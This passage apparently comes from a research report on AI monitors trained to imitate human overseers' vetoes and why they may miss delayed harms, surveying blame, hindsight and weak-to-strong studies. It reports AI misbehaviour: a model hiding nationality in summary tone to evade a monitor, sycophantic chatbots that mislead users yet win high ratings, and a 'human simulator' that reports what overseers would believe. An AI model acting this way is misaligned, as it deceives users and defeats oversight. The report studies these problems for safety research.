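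The extra human step may reduce the danger very little. In the earlier example, removing the test carried an expected loss of about $4,100. If the administrator follows nine in ten of the agent's recommendations, recommending the removal carries an expected loss of about $3,700, still far more than the $50 saved. An overseer should discount the expected loss from bad advice only by the chance that somebody will reject it.

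People don't always blame machines less than humans. Carro and Lagnado describe mixed results from other researchers, in which people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, treated AI and human decision-makers about equally in healthcare, and blamed a farming robot less than a person or company that made the same decision. The role-swap study also concerned instructions rather than ordinary advice, and it asked about an act that any human would recognise as a crime. A person who follows poor advice in good faith might get a lower rating than the bank hacker did, and the adviser might get a higher one.

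### A distant developer, and an AI in two parts

People can rate an actor far from the harm as about as causal as those closer to it. In a fourth study of 160 people, Carro and Lagnado added the company that had built the AI. In one version, the company's own tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, but the company released it anyway to beat its competitors. Brown then ordered the hack. Participants rated the company about as causal as Brown and thought it was the best placed to foresee the harm. In the other version, the company had skipped the tests and Brown had only asked for money. Participants rated the company about as causal as the AI that had done the hacking.

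Adding the company made participants see Brown as less of a cause, and the effect was clear when he had only asked for money. It hardly changed their view of the AI. They may have been dividing responsibility among the humans and judging the AI separately. If overseers think the same way, they may feel less responsible for what they approve when a company has failed to test its agent properly.

In a fifth study, again with 160 people, the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that worked out the steps and a separate tool that carried them out. When Brown had only asked for money, participants gave the tool a causal rating of 78.4, the language model 68.7 and Brown 25.0. Brown had received 50.9 for the same request when the story described a single AI, so describing the machine in more detail halved his rating. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people spread responsibility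 over however many causes a story includes, even though participants were free to rate every cause at 100.

Much of the work on chain length faces this difficulty, because a story with more steps usually contains more things to blame. An early act may then seem less important just because there are more alternatives. When Brown had ordered the hack, however, splitting the AI made almost no difference to his rating, which suggests that a clear intention largely prevents the effect.

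### Longer chains and weaker links

*A Causal Proximity Effect in Moral Judgment* examined chain length more directly, in three experiments with 1,302 people. Longer chains and weaker links made moral judgments more lenient, mainly because participants thought the harm was harder to foresee. The effects of distance were small once the researchers controlled for other differences that earlier experiments had mixed in with it. Knowledge that the links existed substantially affected whether people thought an act was permissible.

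Judgments of permissibility are closer to a veto than judgments of blame are, because they concern whether someone may do a thing at all. So the main problem is probably that the overseer doesn't know the deleted job connects to the backups. This result suggests that the number of steps between the job and the patient may be a smaller problem.

Engelmann (2022), in *The role of causal representations in moral judgment*, similarly argues that a chain of events can make the connection between an act and a harm seem weaker than a direct connection would, and that people then conclude the actor was less able to foresee the harm. This inference can be reasonable, since a harm that requires five uncertain steps is often less likely than one that requires a single step.

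But people also judge an effect to be less likely when the chain leading to it is longer, even if the data give them no reason to. In *Interpolating causal mechanisms*, Stephan, Tentori and colleagues (2021) ran seven experiments in which participants saw data on how often one event followed another. Some participants then learned that the first event caused the second directly, and others learned that it did so through an intermediate step. The data were identical, but people who learned about the step thought the second event was less likely to follow the first.

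To see why this is a mistake, suppose that 100 hospitals delete a backup test and 30 of them later lose records. An investigator discovers that all 30 losses happened because backups had become unreadable without anyone noticing. This explains the losses but doesn't change the rate, which is still 30 out of 100. Stephan and colleagues think people confuse discovering a step that was always there with adding a new one that might fail. They call this the paradox of knowing more.

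In another well-known result, which points the other way, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983 that people rated a California earthquake causing a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people as more probable than a flood drowning that many people anywhere in North America. The added detail can't make a flood more likely, but it presumably made one seem more likely by giving people a way to imagine it.

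The two findings may be compatible, because the participants started with different knowledge. In the experiments by Stephan and colleagues, people already had figures for how often one event followed the other, and the extra step made them doubt those figures. People asked about a flood had no such figures and had to think of ways it might happen. The hospital's overseer is in the same position as the people asked about a flood. Describing how a deleted test could lead to lost records would probably make the danger seem more real to somebody who had never considered it, but it might slightly reassure an expert who already knew how often such deletions cause harm. None of these experiments tested this on overseers, and either effect could move someone's estimate away from the true probability.

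### Chains that would hold in other circumstances

Chains of equal length can differ in how easily something could have interrupted them. In *Causal Responsibility and Robust Causation*, Grinfeld, Lagnado and colleagues (2020) call a chain robust if the act would still have led to the result under many different background conditions. In their first experiment, 102 people watched animations of a player throwing a dart at a board. A throw near the edge earned a roll of one die, a throw in the middle rings two dice, and a throw near the centre three. The player won if the total was six or more.

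One die wins in only one of six cases, two dice in 26 of 36, and three dice in 206 of 216. A player who wins after throwing near the edge therefore needed a lucky roll, while a player who throws near the centre would have won with almost any roll. To compare identical wins, the researchers used clips in which the total was exactly six with one, two or three dice. Across their experiments, people held the player more responsible for a result when the chain leading to it was more robust.

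In the dart game, the more robust throw also makes a win more likely, so later experiments held the probability constant. Grinfeld and colleagues illustrate this with two invented drugs. Drug X cures 60% of patients whatever their background condition. Drug Y cures every patient with one condition and 20% of those with another. If the two conditions are equally common, each drug cures 60% overall, but X works in more circumstances. When the researchers separated robustness from probability in this way, responsibility ratings still rose with robustness, but ratings of how strongly the act caused the result did not.

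Robustness shouldn't matter to an overseer once the probability of harm is fixed. An action with a 1% chance of losing the hospital's records is equally bad whether the loss depends on one rare coincidence or could happen in a dozen ways. A story about an accident, though, describes only the route events took. The path from the deleted job through a faulty update to a disk failure in week six looks fragile, because changing almost any detail would have saved the records. But the hospital could also have needed its backups after a fire, an attack or a mistaken deletion, and without the test, the backups could have been unreadable in any of these cases. Someone who judges only from the one story will probably think removing the test was less dangerous than it was.

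The experiments on robustness also don't closely match the problem of delayed harm. They concern people who were trying to bring about the result, and in the first experiment the result was a win in a game. It is less clear whether people apply the same standard to accidental harm.

### Rules that have nothing to do with the harm

In many of these experiments, broken rules have a large effect on what people judge to be the cause. In their legal model, Knobe and Shapiro assume that this is because people imagine the rule-breaker behaving properly. The main rival explanation is that people want to blame the rule-breaker. Two other explanations are that "caused it" ordinarily means something close to "is responsible for it", and that it has this meaning only in some conversations.

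In *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, Güver and Kneer (2025) ran five experiments with 2,688 people, using pointless rules to try to tell these explanations apart. In the first, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the stage effects, fires coloured powder over the crowd. Nobody knows the powder can burn. It catches fire on Mark's cigarette and injures several people.

Some participants read that the festival had banned smoking, and others that Mark had broken a dress code by coming in his underwear. A third group read that the organisers had asked everybody to wear a green cap to set a world record, and that Mark hadn't worn one. A fourth group's version mentioned no rule. Compared with the fourth group, Mark's causal rating was 1.01 standard deviations (a measure of how widely answers vary) higher when he broke the smoking ban, 0.63 higher when he ignored the dress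 code, and 0.45 higher when he didn't wear the cap.

Wearing a cap would not have stopped the powder from igniting, so the result is hard to explain by saying that people imagined Mark following the rule. It is also hard to reconcile with the view that "cause" simply means "responsible", because going without a cap shouldn't make Mark responsible for burns. Güver and Kneer think the best explanation is that people wanted to blame him. In their analysis, the broken rules had no detectable effect on causal ratings once blame was accounted for.

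In a second experiment, 287 people read the version with no rule next to one with a broken rule, and the effects of the cap and the dress code disappeared. More than 80% of those who compared the cap story with the no-rule version gave Mark the same causal rating in both. This seems to count against one possible defence of the first explanation, that people imagine Mark being absent altogether because organisers who enforced the dress code would have sent him home, along with his cigarette. That reasoning should be just as convincing when participants see the versions together.

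The smoking ban still raised Mark's rating by 0.70 standard deviations in the side-by-side test. Most people apparently believe, even on reflection, that breaking a relevant rule makes someone more of a cause. This is a problem for the view that the whole effect is a bias. Güver and Kneer suggest that some biases survive reflection, as optical illusions do, but they also accept that a relevant rule may properly affect how responsible someone is. The evidence seems to support a mixed view, in which people have a considered reason to care about relevant rules but also tend to react to any rule with less thought.

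An overseer with the same tendency could pay attention to the wrong actions. Suppose one agent ignores the hospital's file-naming policy while deleting an empty folder, and another removes the backup test while following every instruction. The first agent's action might attract more suspicion, although it can hardly hurt anyone. Showing overseers pairs of similar actions might help, since comparison removed most of the effect in the experiments, but an agent normally proposes its actions one at a time.

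### Judgments made before the harm

Distance generally makes people more lenient in these studies, but control, intention and a broken rule can outweigh it. The distant developer got a high rating because it neglected or ignored its safety tests, and Adam got one because he ordered the attack. The agent that removes the backup test has neither fault, so nothing offsets its distance from the patient. However, almost all of these participants learned from a short story that the harm had happened and how each act contributed. The hospital's overseer has to decide without that knowledge, and may never get as far as comparing the agent with the technician.

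Two experiments by Güver and Kneer come closer to the overseer's position. One gave 960 people a scenario in which a man named Mark leaves rubbish bags outside his apartment building. Sparks from nearby construction work set the bags alight, the building catches fire, and several tenants are injured. Before learning about the fire, about half of the participants judged how foreseeable an accident was. The others answered afterwards and generally thought it more foreseeable, which is known as hindsight bias.

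In one version, Mark had broken a rule requiring tenants to tie their bags with a sailor's knot. Before learning about the fire, people did not think this made an accident more foreseeable. Once they knew about the fire, the same people rated Mark 0.77 standard deviations higher as a cause because of the knot. The pointless rule seems to have affected how much they attributed the harm to him, but not how well they thought he could have predicted it. A similar experiment with 680 people, about a stray bullet from a shooting range, gave the same pattern when the pointless rule was a ban on snacks.

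A relevant rule did change people's judgments. When the city had banned leaving objects near building entrances, participants rated an accident 0.79 standard deviations more foreseeable, before they knew that anything had caught fire. They probably inferred from the ban that somebody had already considered the danger. If the hospital had a rule against removing backup tests without the storage team's approval, an overseer who had never thought about unreadable backups might at least ask the team what the tests were for.

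## Do monitors that imitate human judges inherit these limits?

The court cases and experiments suggest an argument against relying on an imitating monitor to stop delayed harm:

1. People veto an action when they expect harm and would hold the action responsible for it.
2. They hold an action less responsible when the harm is remote, comes about through somebody else's wrongdoing, or follows from normal conduct.
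3. A monitor trained on their vetoes reproduces this pattern.

If all this is true, the monitor will block too few actions that do harm in these ways, such as removing the hospital's backup test. Each premise is open to doubt, but a version of the argument holds even if people's vetoes don't depend on blame.

### Blame looks back and a veto looks ahead

Holding somebody responsible for harm is different from stopping them. As Knobe and Shapiro point out, a court can convict someone of attempted murder for shooting at a person and missing, but the intended victim can't sue for battery. Criminal law and regulation can apply before anyone is hurt, while negligence law applies only after an injury. A veto is more like regulation, so a careful overseer might block whatever looks too risky, regardless of who would be to blame.

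But an overseer can't veto an action because of a harm that never comes to mind, or one that seems too unlikely to matter. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, measured how much people's judgments of a harm's likelihood change once it has happened. In their study, 76 Stanford students heard evidence about a city's new drawbridge. The city could pay $100,000 a year to keep an operator on duty through the winter, who would raise the bridge if ice or debris threatened to dam the river. A flood would do about $1 million of damage, so the instructions told students to favour the operator if the chance of a preventable flood was above 10% a year.

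One group heard the evidence at a planning hearing, before anything had gone wrong, and 6 of 25 students (24%) chose to hire the operator. The others heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after a flood had damaged a bakery, and 29 of 51 (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. For about half of the trial group, the judge warned about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events could have gone differently, but these instructions made almost no difference.

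The students who decided beforehand were probably right. The river had reached dangerous levels in only five of the previous 60 years, or about 8%, and had never risen as high as the new bridge. Unless debris was likely to block the river in an ordinary year, the chance of a flood was below 10%, which means most of the trial group blamed the city for a reasonable decision.

Kamin and Rachlinski considered whether the two groups decided differently because a trial is about assigning blame. They thought hindsight was the better explanation, because both groups had to base their decision on the probability of a flood, and the trial group gave higher estimates. However, students who reached the same decision gave similar estimates in both groups. Some may have decided on liability first and then chosen an estimate to fit.

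Hastie and Viscusi in 1998, and Strohmaier and colleagues in 2021, also found that people who knew about a harm thought it more foreseeable and the defendant more negligent. Other researchers have found a larger effect when the harm was more severe. Court decisions therefore probably overstate what an overseer would notice in advance. A jury that knew the records had been lost would find the danger of removing the backup test much easier to see than the overseer did.

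Not all of this change is a mistake. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article, treats the outcome as possible evidence about the quality of the original decision. Suppose 1% of jobs that look unused are essential, and removing an essential job has a 1 in 27 chance of losing the hospital's records, compared with 1 in 100,000 for any other job. If the hospital removes a job that looks unused and then loses its records, the probability that the job was essential rises from 1% to about 97%. An investigator should therefore think the removal was more dangerous than the overseer did, but that doesn't mean the overseer should have known.

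The first premise should therefore be weakened to the claim that people veto an action only if they foresee the harm and think it likely enough to matter. It is uncertain whether they also consider who would be to blame, but the argument doesn't depend on this, because overseers won't veto an action over a harm they don't foresee.

### Distant actors and better questions

The second premise tends to hold, but Adam, who ordered an attack, and the developer that skipped its safety tests are clear exceptions. The hospital's agent did nothing comparable, so the premise seems to hold for routine tidying, mainly because tidying is normal and its danger is hard to see.

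The discount also depends on what people are judging. Carro and Lagnado's participants partly excused an AI even though they recognised that the harm depended on it. When Brown ordered the AI to hack the accounts, participants gave him 86.8 out of 100 for blame and the AI 47.5. But when asked how likely the bank's losses would have been without each party, they rated them about equally unlikely, at 24.0 without Brown and 21.8 without the AI.

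When the developer had ignored its own test results, participants blamed Brown more, even though they thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants may have been thinking of the general danger that the AI could help somebody attack a bank, rather than this particular hack.

This gives some reason to ask overseers "Could this kind of harm follow?" instead of "Should the agent be allowed to do this?", because the first question leaves much less room for thoughts about whose fault the harm would be. For example, an overseer can consider whether removing the job could leave bad backups unnoticed without having to think about the technician or the extortionist.

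Changing the question has two limits. Somebody must already have thought of the kind of harm, and the overseer must still judge how likely it is, since almost anything could lead to harm somehow. The students at the planning hearing were asked a question like this, which named a specific danger and a threshold, and most still declined the precaution. A better question may remove the discount for other people's wrongdoing, but it can't give the overseer missing facts about the backups.

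### Do language models judge causes as people do?

A monitor built on a language model could learn human habits of judgment from veto data, or already have them from the text it learned to predict. *MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested for the second possibility with stories from psychology papers. In one, a merry-go-round horse can hold only one child. Suzy is sitting on it when Billy, who isn't allowed on, climbs up too, and the horse breaks. People tend to say that Billy caused the break, although it took the weight of both children.

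The researchers collected 144 stories about causes and 62 moral dilemmas, and 25 people answered a yes-or-no question about each. They sorted the answers into yes, no and ambiguous, and counted how often a model's answer fell into the same category. GPT-4 did best, but it matched people on only 43% of the causal stories and 42% of the dilemmas.

The facts also affected the models' answers differently than people's. People were about 25 percentage points more likely to call an event a cause when it was abnormal. Abnormality had a larger effect on OpenAI's text-davinci-003 than on people, and almost no effect on some smaller models. Broken rules affected people's judgments more than unusual events did, but text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT tended to show the opposite pattern. A monitor with that tendency might stop an unusual command and allow a forbidden one that agents often run.

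In *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025) tested several later models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on yes-or-no questions about 1,093 stories. Without help, most models gave the majority's answer between 55% and 65% of the time. Four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged only 66%. The answer key treats a 51–49 split among the original participants the same as a unanimous vote, so an individual will almost inevitably disagree with it sometimes.

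Zhang and colleagues then split the task into stages. A model listed the events and judged whether each was necessary or sufficient for the outcome, whether it broke a norm, whether somebody intended it and when it happened. Fixed rules turned these judgments into an answer. Every model improved, with GPT-4 rising from 64% to 72%. This suggests that the human pattern is regular enough for a model to follow when it is stated explicitly.

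In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested how 32 models assign responsibility and blame. In one of their stories, a general orders a strike on either of two abandoned buildings, unaware that workers are cleaning one of them. A platoon leader who knows about the workers chooses that building, and a soldier who also knows carries out the strike. The models rated each person's responsibility and blame as high, medium, low or none. The best model, Grok-4.3, gave the same rating as two psychology experts 58% of the time. Its ranking of the people in each story correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.63, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

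Among the 23 open-source models, agreement with the experts rose with model size. Yu and colleagues also altered the internal activity of five small models. Strengthening the activity that represented a person's intention, or their obligation to prevent the harm, generally raised the model's ratings of responsibility and blame, as theories of human judgment predict. Altering the activity that represented whether the person knew what would happen, or could have prevented it, had less consistent effects. A model that represents obligation in this way already has the representation it needs to learn that the technician should have read the warning.

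So a language model has a rough copy of human judgment even before it sees vetoes. Where its judgments differ from people's, it isn't necessarily better at foreseeing harm, and these tests didn't measure foresight because the stories described what had happened. Larger models could make the problem worse, because a model that predicts human judgments better should also imitate overseers better.

### Does a strong model copy weak labels?

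A capable monitor might know things that its overseers don't, such as what a job that restores backups is for. Training on their vetoes might then bring out this knowledge instead of replacing it with their mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a similar hope at OpenAI. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They measured success as

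share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on the small model's labels, and the ceiling is the large model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling.

On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was a model at the level of GPT-2, and nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers. But when predicting which chatbot reply people would prefer, the student models usually recovered only about 10%. Of the tasks tested, this one is the closest to predicting vetoes.

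The students also copied mistakes, often agreeing with the supervisor more frequently than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, both must be wrong together in at least 10% of cases. Burns and colleagues note that a model trained in the ordinary way on unlimited labels should eventually imitate its supervisor perfectly. Collecting more veto data could therefore make a monitor imitate its overseers more closely without making it any safer.

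Larger students copied fewer errors, which is a more hopeful result. Burns and colleagues suspect that small models' mistakes are hard for other models to imitate. They warn that human mistakes may be easier to imitate, because future models will probably have learned a great deal about how people behave. Yu and colleagues' findings on model size fit this warning.

Recent theory helps explain which errors get through. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, divide a supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part that it can't. For the simplest kind of student they study, and a single supervisor, the result is

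supervisor's error = representable part + unrepresentable part

student's error = representable part + A

where A is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels. The student filters out the unrepresentable part and inherits all of the rest. In one example, supervisors whose average squared error is 5 produce a student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on whether their largest mistakes are of a kind the student can represent.

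A monitor would very easily represent the habit of approving any deletion of a job that looks unused, unlike the scattered lapses that come from tiredness. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression. A student can reduce its teacher's noise, but the teacher's blind spots limit what the student can achieve, and to match the teacher, the student discards information it could have learned.

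Some theoretical results are more encouraging. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) identifies conditions under which the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a student can learn at the best possible rate even when more data doesn't improve its teacher. This can happen even when most of the teacher's error is systematic, so a student doesn't always inherit its teacher's systematic errors.

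All four theoretical papers study much simpler learners than a modern language model, so they show what can happen more than what will happen. The teachers in the encouraging results are also mathematical models that learned the task imperfectly, whereas the hospital's overseer has never learned what the job does and will approve every similar deletion. A monitor would need information from another source to conclude that all of those approvals were wrong.

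Such errors are hard to find because they look like reliable judgments. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes labelling errors caused by ambiguous cases, a person's systematic tendencies, and a person's inconsistency. Asking overseers to judge the same action twice would reveal inconsistency, but it would not expose the error if they approved the removal both times and agreed with all their colleagues. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that confidently wrong labels are especially damaging when a model meets cases unlike those it trained on, and proposes using a model's internal activity to decide which labels to trust.

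Li and Cai prove that unlabelled examples are not always enough to determine which supervisor to trust. They construct two possible worlds in which each of two supervisors gives the same labels in both. In one world, the best student gives the first supervisor five-eighths of the weight, and in the other only three-eighths. A limited number of correct labels can resolve the question, and the number needed depends on the differences between supervisors, not on the student's complexity. For delayed harms, correct labels are hard to obtain because somebody has to trace each outcome back to the action that caused it.

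### Predicting the overseer or reporting the facts

Even a monitor that has detected a danger might not report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose plans whose predicted video looks good. Some plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The system must account for the swap or tampering to predict the video correctly, but people watching the video couldn't tell that it had happened.

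Suppose engineers add a component that answers questions about the vault, and train it on cases simple enough for people to label. It could learn to be a "direct translator", which puts what the system has worked out into human terms, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. If somebody has stolen the diamond and tampered with the camera, the translator answers that the diamond is gone and the simulator answers that it is still there, as a table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* shows.

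When people label every training case correctly, the translator and the simulator give the same answers, so training on the labels can't favour the translator. When people make mistakes, training favours the simulator, because it copies the mistakes. Engineers could try rewarding answers that vary more, since the simulator gives the same answer whether or not the diamond is there. But a component could earn that reward by adding random variation to its answers.

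An imitating monitor is a human simulator by design. Suppose it infers from the backup job's code that nothing else checks the backups, but predicts that the overseer won't notice this. The correct output under its training is then "allow".

This makes the third premise strong for a monitor trained only to match human vetoes. It is weaker for a language model that judges actions mainly from its own knowledge, with written rules and only a few human decisions. Such a monitor may still share some human habits, but its training doesn't penalise it each time it detects something people missed.

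### Blocking too much

Ignoring remote harms has a practical benefit, because almost every action is eventually a but-for cause of some harm. A monitor that blocked all such causes would have to stop the hospital from installing software updates, buying disks and hiring technicians. It might also cause harm itself, for example if blocking the deletion of old files left no room for new backups.

A monitor therefore has to be somewhat selective. Suppose the hospital's agent proposes 10,000 deletions a year. Ten of them each carry the earlier 1 in 243 chance of a $1 million loss, the rest are harmless, and each block costs $50. Blocking everything would cost $500,000 and prevent an expected loss of about $41,000. Blocking only the ten dangerous deletions would prevent the same loss for $500. A monitor that caught all ten could block about 820 deletions in total before the blocks cost more than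 they saved, or around 80 false alarms for each dangerous deletion.

So the hospital can tolerate many false alarms, as long as the monitor ranks the dangerous deletions above most of the harmless ones. A discount based on blame doesn't improve that ranking.

Judgments made after the harm can lead to the opposite error. If the true chance of a flood at the drawbridge was 5% a year, the operator would cost $100,000 to prevent an expected loss of $50,000. Kamin and Rachlinski warn that when courts judge too harshly in hindsight, people who might be sued will spend more on precautions than the danger justifies. A monitor trained on such verdicts would probably block too much. Overseers who see simulated consequences before they judge also risk making this error.

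### Which hospital cases the argument covers

The argument fits the extortionist best, because the harm is remote, comes about through a serious crime, and begins with ordinary tidying. It fits the careless technician less well, because people would probably see closing a warning unread as a smaller wrong, and an overseer might reasonably expect technicians to read most warnings.

When the disk fails, there is no later wrongdoer to blame. Overseers would approve the removal mainly because they didn't know what the job was for, so the argument needs only the weakened first premise to cover this case. The argument as stated doesn't cover the 200 cuts to the backup period, because the mistake there is in the total, not in any single judgment.

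The first premise, as originally stated, is the weakest, because none of these experiments measured whether blame affects vetoes. Researchers could test it by telling two groups of overseers that removing a job carries the same small chance of losing the records, through a disk failure for one group and through extortion for the other. If both groups blocked the removal equally often, blame would not be limiting their vetoes.

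## Judging with simulated outcomes or far-sighted approval

An imitating monitor misses most delayed harms because the overseers it copies miss them. One response is to change how overseers judge, and researchers have proposed two ways to do this. In hindsight simulation, people see a simulation of an action's consequences before they rate it. In far-sighted approval, people rate how useful each step looks for the future, and engineers train the agent on those ratings instead of on later results. Both proposals are meant for training AI systems, not for blocking their actions, which matters because the two proposals conflict.

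### Ratings given too early

People usually rate an AI system's help before they know how it turned out. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen et al., 2026) describes a browser extension that asks for a rating just after a chatbot conversation and again when the user opens an email on a similar topic. Eight people used it for two weeks and gave 71 pairs of ratings, with an average of 44 hours between the two ratings in a pair. Their trust in the chatbot's answer changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned it no longer applied.

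This is weak evidence because there were so few participants. Only trust, one of five measures, changed significantly, and only just (p = 0.045). An email on the same topic also doesn't prove that anyone had acted on the advice.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, from users of Anthropic's Claude. The researchers looked for conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, to value judgments that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values. In user feedback, conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that the AI had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers mostly measured the potential for harm, since a chat rarely shows what happened afterwards, and they accept that some people may like to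 defer to the AI.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports a similar split. People thought flattering replies were better, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. But they became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair a conflict.

These people had some chance of discovering that the advice was bad, because they might act on it themselves. The hospital's overseer never hears about the lost records, and so has a much smaller chance.

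### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain why early ratings can be worse than merely uninformed. Let s be a possible state of the world, such as whether a television has the feature that a customer needs. Let z be the customer's state of mind after talking to a chatbot, and U(s, z) how well things turn out for the customer, given what they then decide to do. Two values are possible:

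foresight value = sum over s of b(s | z) × U(s, z)

hindsight value = sum over s of p(s) × U(s, z)

In the foresight value, b(s | z) is the probability the customer assigns to each state. It depends on z, and therefore on what the chatbot told them. In the hindsight value, p(s) comes from a world model that doesn't take the conversation as input, so what the chatbot says can't change it.

For example, suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. The set on offer has a 20% chance of being suitable. An honest chatbot explains this, and the customer buys nothing. A dishonest one convinces the customer to buy it by saying the chance is 95%. The foresight value of that purchase is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, but its hindsight value is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. Training on immediate ratings therefore favours the lie, while training on hindsight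 ratings favours honesty.

In hindsight simulation, a program called a world model predicts what the customer will do and what will happen as a result, and the person rating the chatbot sees this prediction before giving a rating. The prediction can be wrong without giving the chatbot a reason to lie, because the chatbot's words don't affect the world model's errors.

### A shopping experiment

Liang and colleagues tested the idea with chatbots that advised customers on products, restaurants and online courses. The customer had one essential requirement and had to ask the chatbot which of three options met it. The researchers measured the result with a score they called true utility, which was −1 if the customer bought something unsuitable and 0 if they bought nothing. For a suitable purchase, the score was the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid.

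One small model trained on immediate feedback reached an average satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its true utility fell to −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was only 0.41, but true utility rose to 0.18. True utility still reached 0.12 when the small model itself simulated the outcomes, which supports the claim that the simulation needn't be very accurate.

The researchers then recruited 200 people for a study with 10 shopping scenarios. Half the participants used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on simulated hindsight. Participants asked questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

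| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost identical, so no one could tell from them which chatbot was misleading people. The difference appeared only once the customers knew what they had bought.

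These people tested the finished chatbots, but the training feedback came from a language model playing the customer. That is probably a minor weakness, because in a separate check on 10 scenarios the model always preferred the same shop as the majority of 30 people. A bigger weakness for this report's question is that the delay spanned a single purchase. Participants typically finished the study in about five minutes, and no other person's decision came between the advice and the result.

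### Simulated futures for an overseer

Overseers could use the same method to produce veto data. Suppose a simulator plays out the months after an agent removes the hospital's backup test, and the hospital loses its records in 1 of every 27 simulated futures, as in the earlier example. An overseer who sees only one simulated future will usually see nothing go wrong. With 100 futures, there is a 98% chance that at least one shows the loss. The overseer would also need to know how many futures ended that way, because people who see only a bad one will probably overestimate the danger, as jurors do after a real accident.

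Showing overseers one simulated future per decision could still be enough to train a monitor. If they block a removal whenever its simulated future includes lost records, they will block about 1 in 27 removals of this kind and almost no harmless tidying. Their labels will look inconsistent, but a well-trained monitor would learn to score these removals at about 0.04 and harmless tidying near zero, so a threshold of 0.01 would catch the removals every time. The monitor's score would then estimate how likely the harm is, at least in the simulator, rather than what overseers can foresee.

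The simulation has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues show that if it stops after N steps, a comparison between two courses of action can still be wrong by up to

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

where r_max and r_min are the best and worst rewards possible in one step, and γ is the discount applied to each further step. If a step is a day and γ is 0.99, a 30-day simulation could miss up to 73% of the largest possible difference, and a one-year simulation up to 2.5%. At the hospital, a 30-day simulation would end 12 days before the disk failed.

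Simulated outcomes might also lead the overseer to judge by blame again. An overseer who has never thought of the extortionist can't excuse the agent by blaming the extortionist. After watching a simulation of the attack, the overseer may react as people did in the blame experiments, and allow the removal because the lost records look like the extortionist's fault. Here too, it would probably be better to ask the overseer about the outcome than about who is responsible.

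The main obstacle is building an accurate simulator. In the shopping experiment, the researchers had written each product's features in a table, so simulating the outcome took little more than comparing the chosen item with the customer's requirement. At the hospital, a simulator would have to include that nothing else checks the backups and that a routine update can make them unreadable. If it leaves these facts out, the overseer will see 100 futures in which nothing goes wrong and approve the removal with more confidence than before. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a world model may not capture processes with many stages.

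### Approving one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, were worried about agents that learn harmful plans which no overseer can recognise. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent tries many sequences of actions, and training strengthens each action according to the rewards that follow:

ordinary training: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The first action gets credit for everything it makes possible later, even if nobody understands how it helped. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", and it replaces the later rewards with an overseer's opinion:

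MONA: r₁ + approval₁

Here approval₁ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the first action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what follows. The agent can still learn to act for the long term, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

In one of the researchers' tests, a language model handled loan applications in two steps. It first summarised the application, and a monitor penalised any reference to the applicant's nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the loan after reading only its own summary. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. Correct decisions earned 1 point and wrong ones lost 1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

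With ordinary training, the model scored well above 0.4 even though the monitor almost never penalised it. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. For a Welsh applicant who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, it described her debts as very low compared with her income. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", the summary warned that she had very little money to spare. The model's performance dropped sharply when they switched nationalities, which confirmed that it was using nationality.

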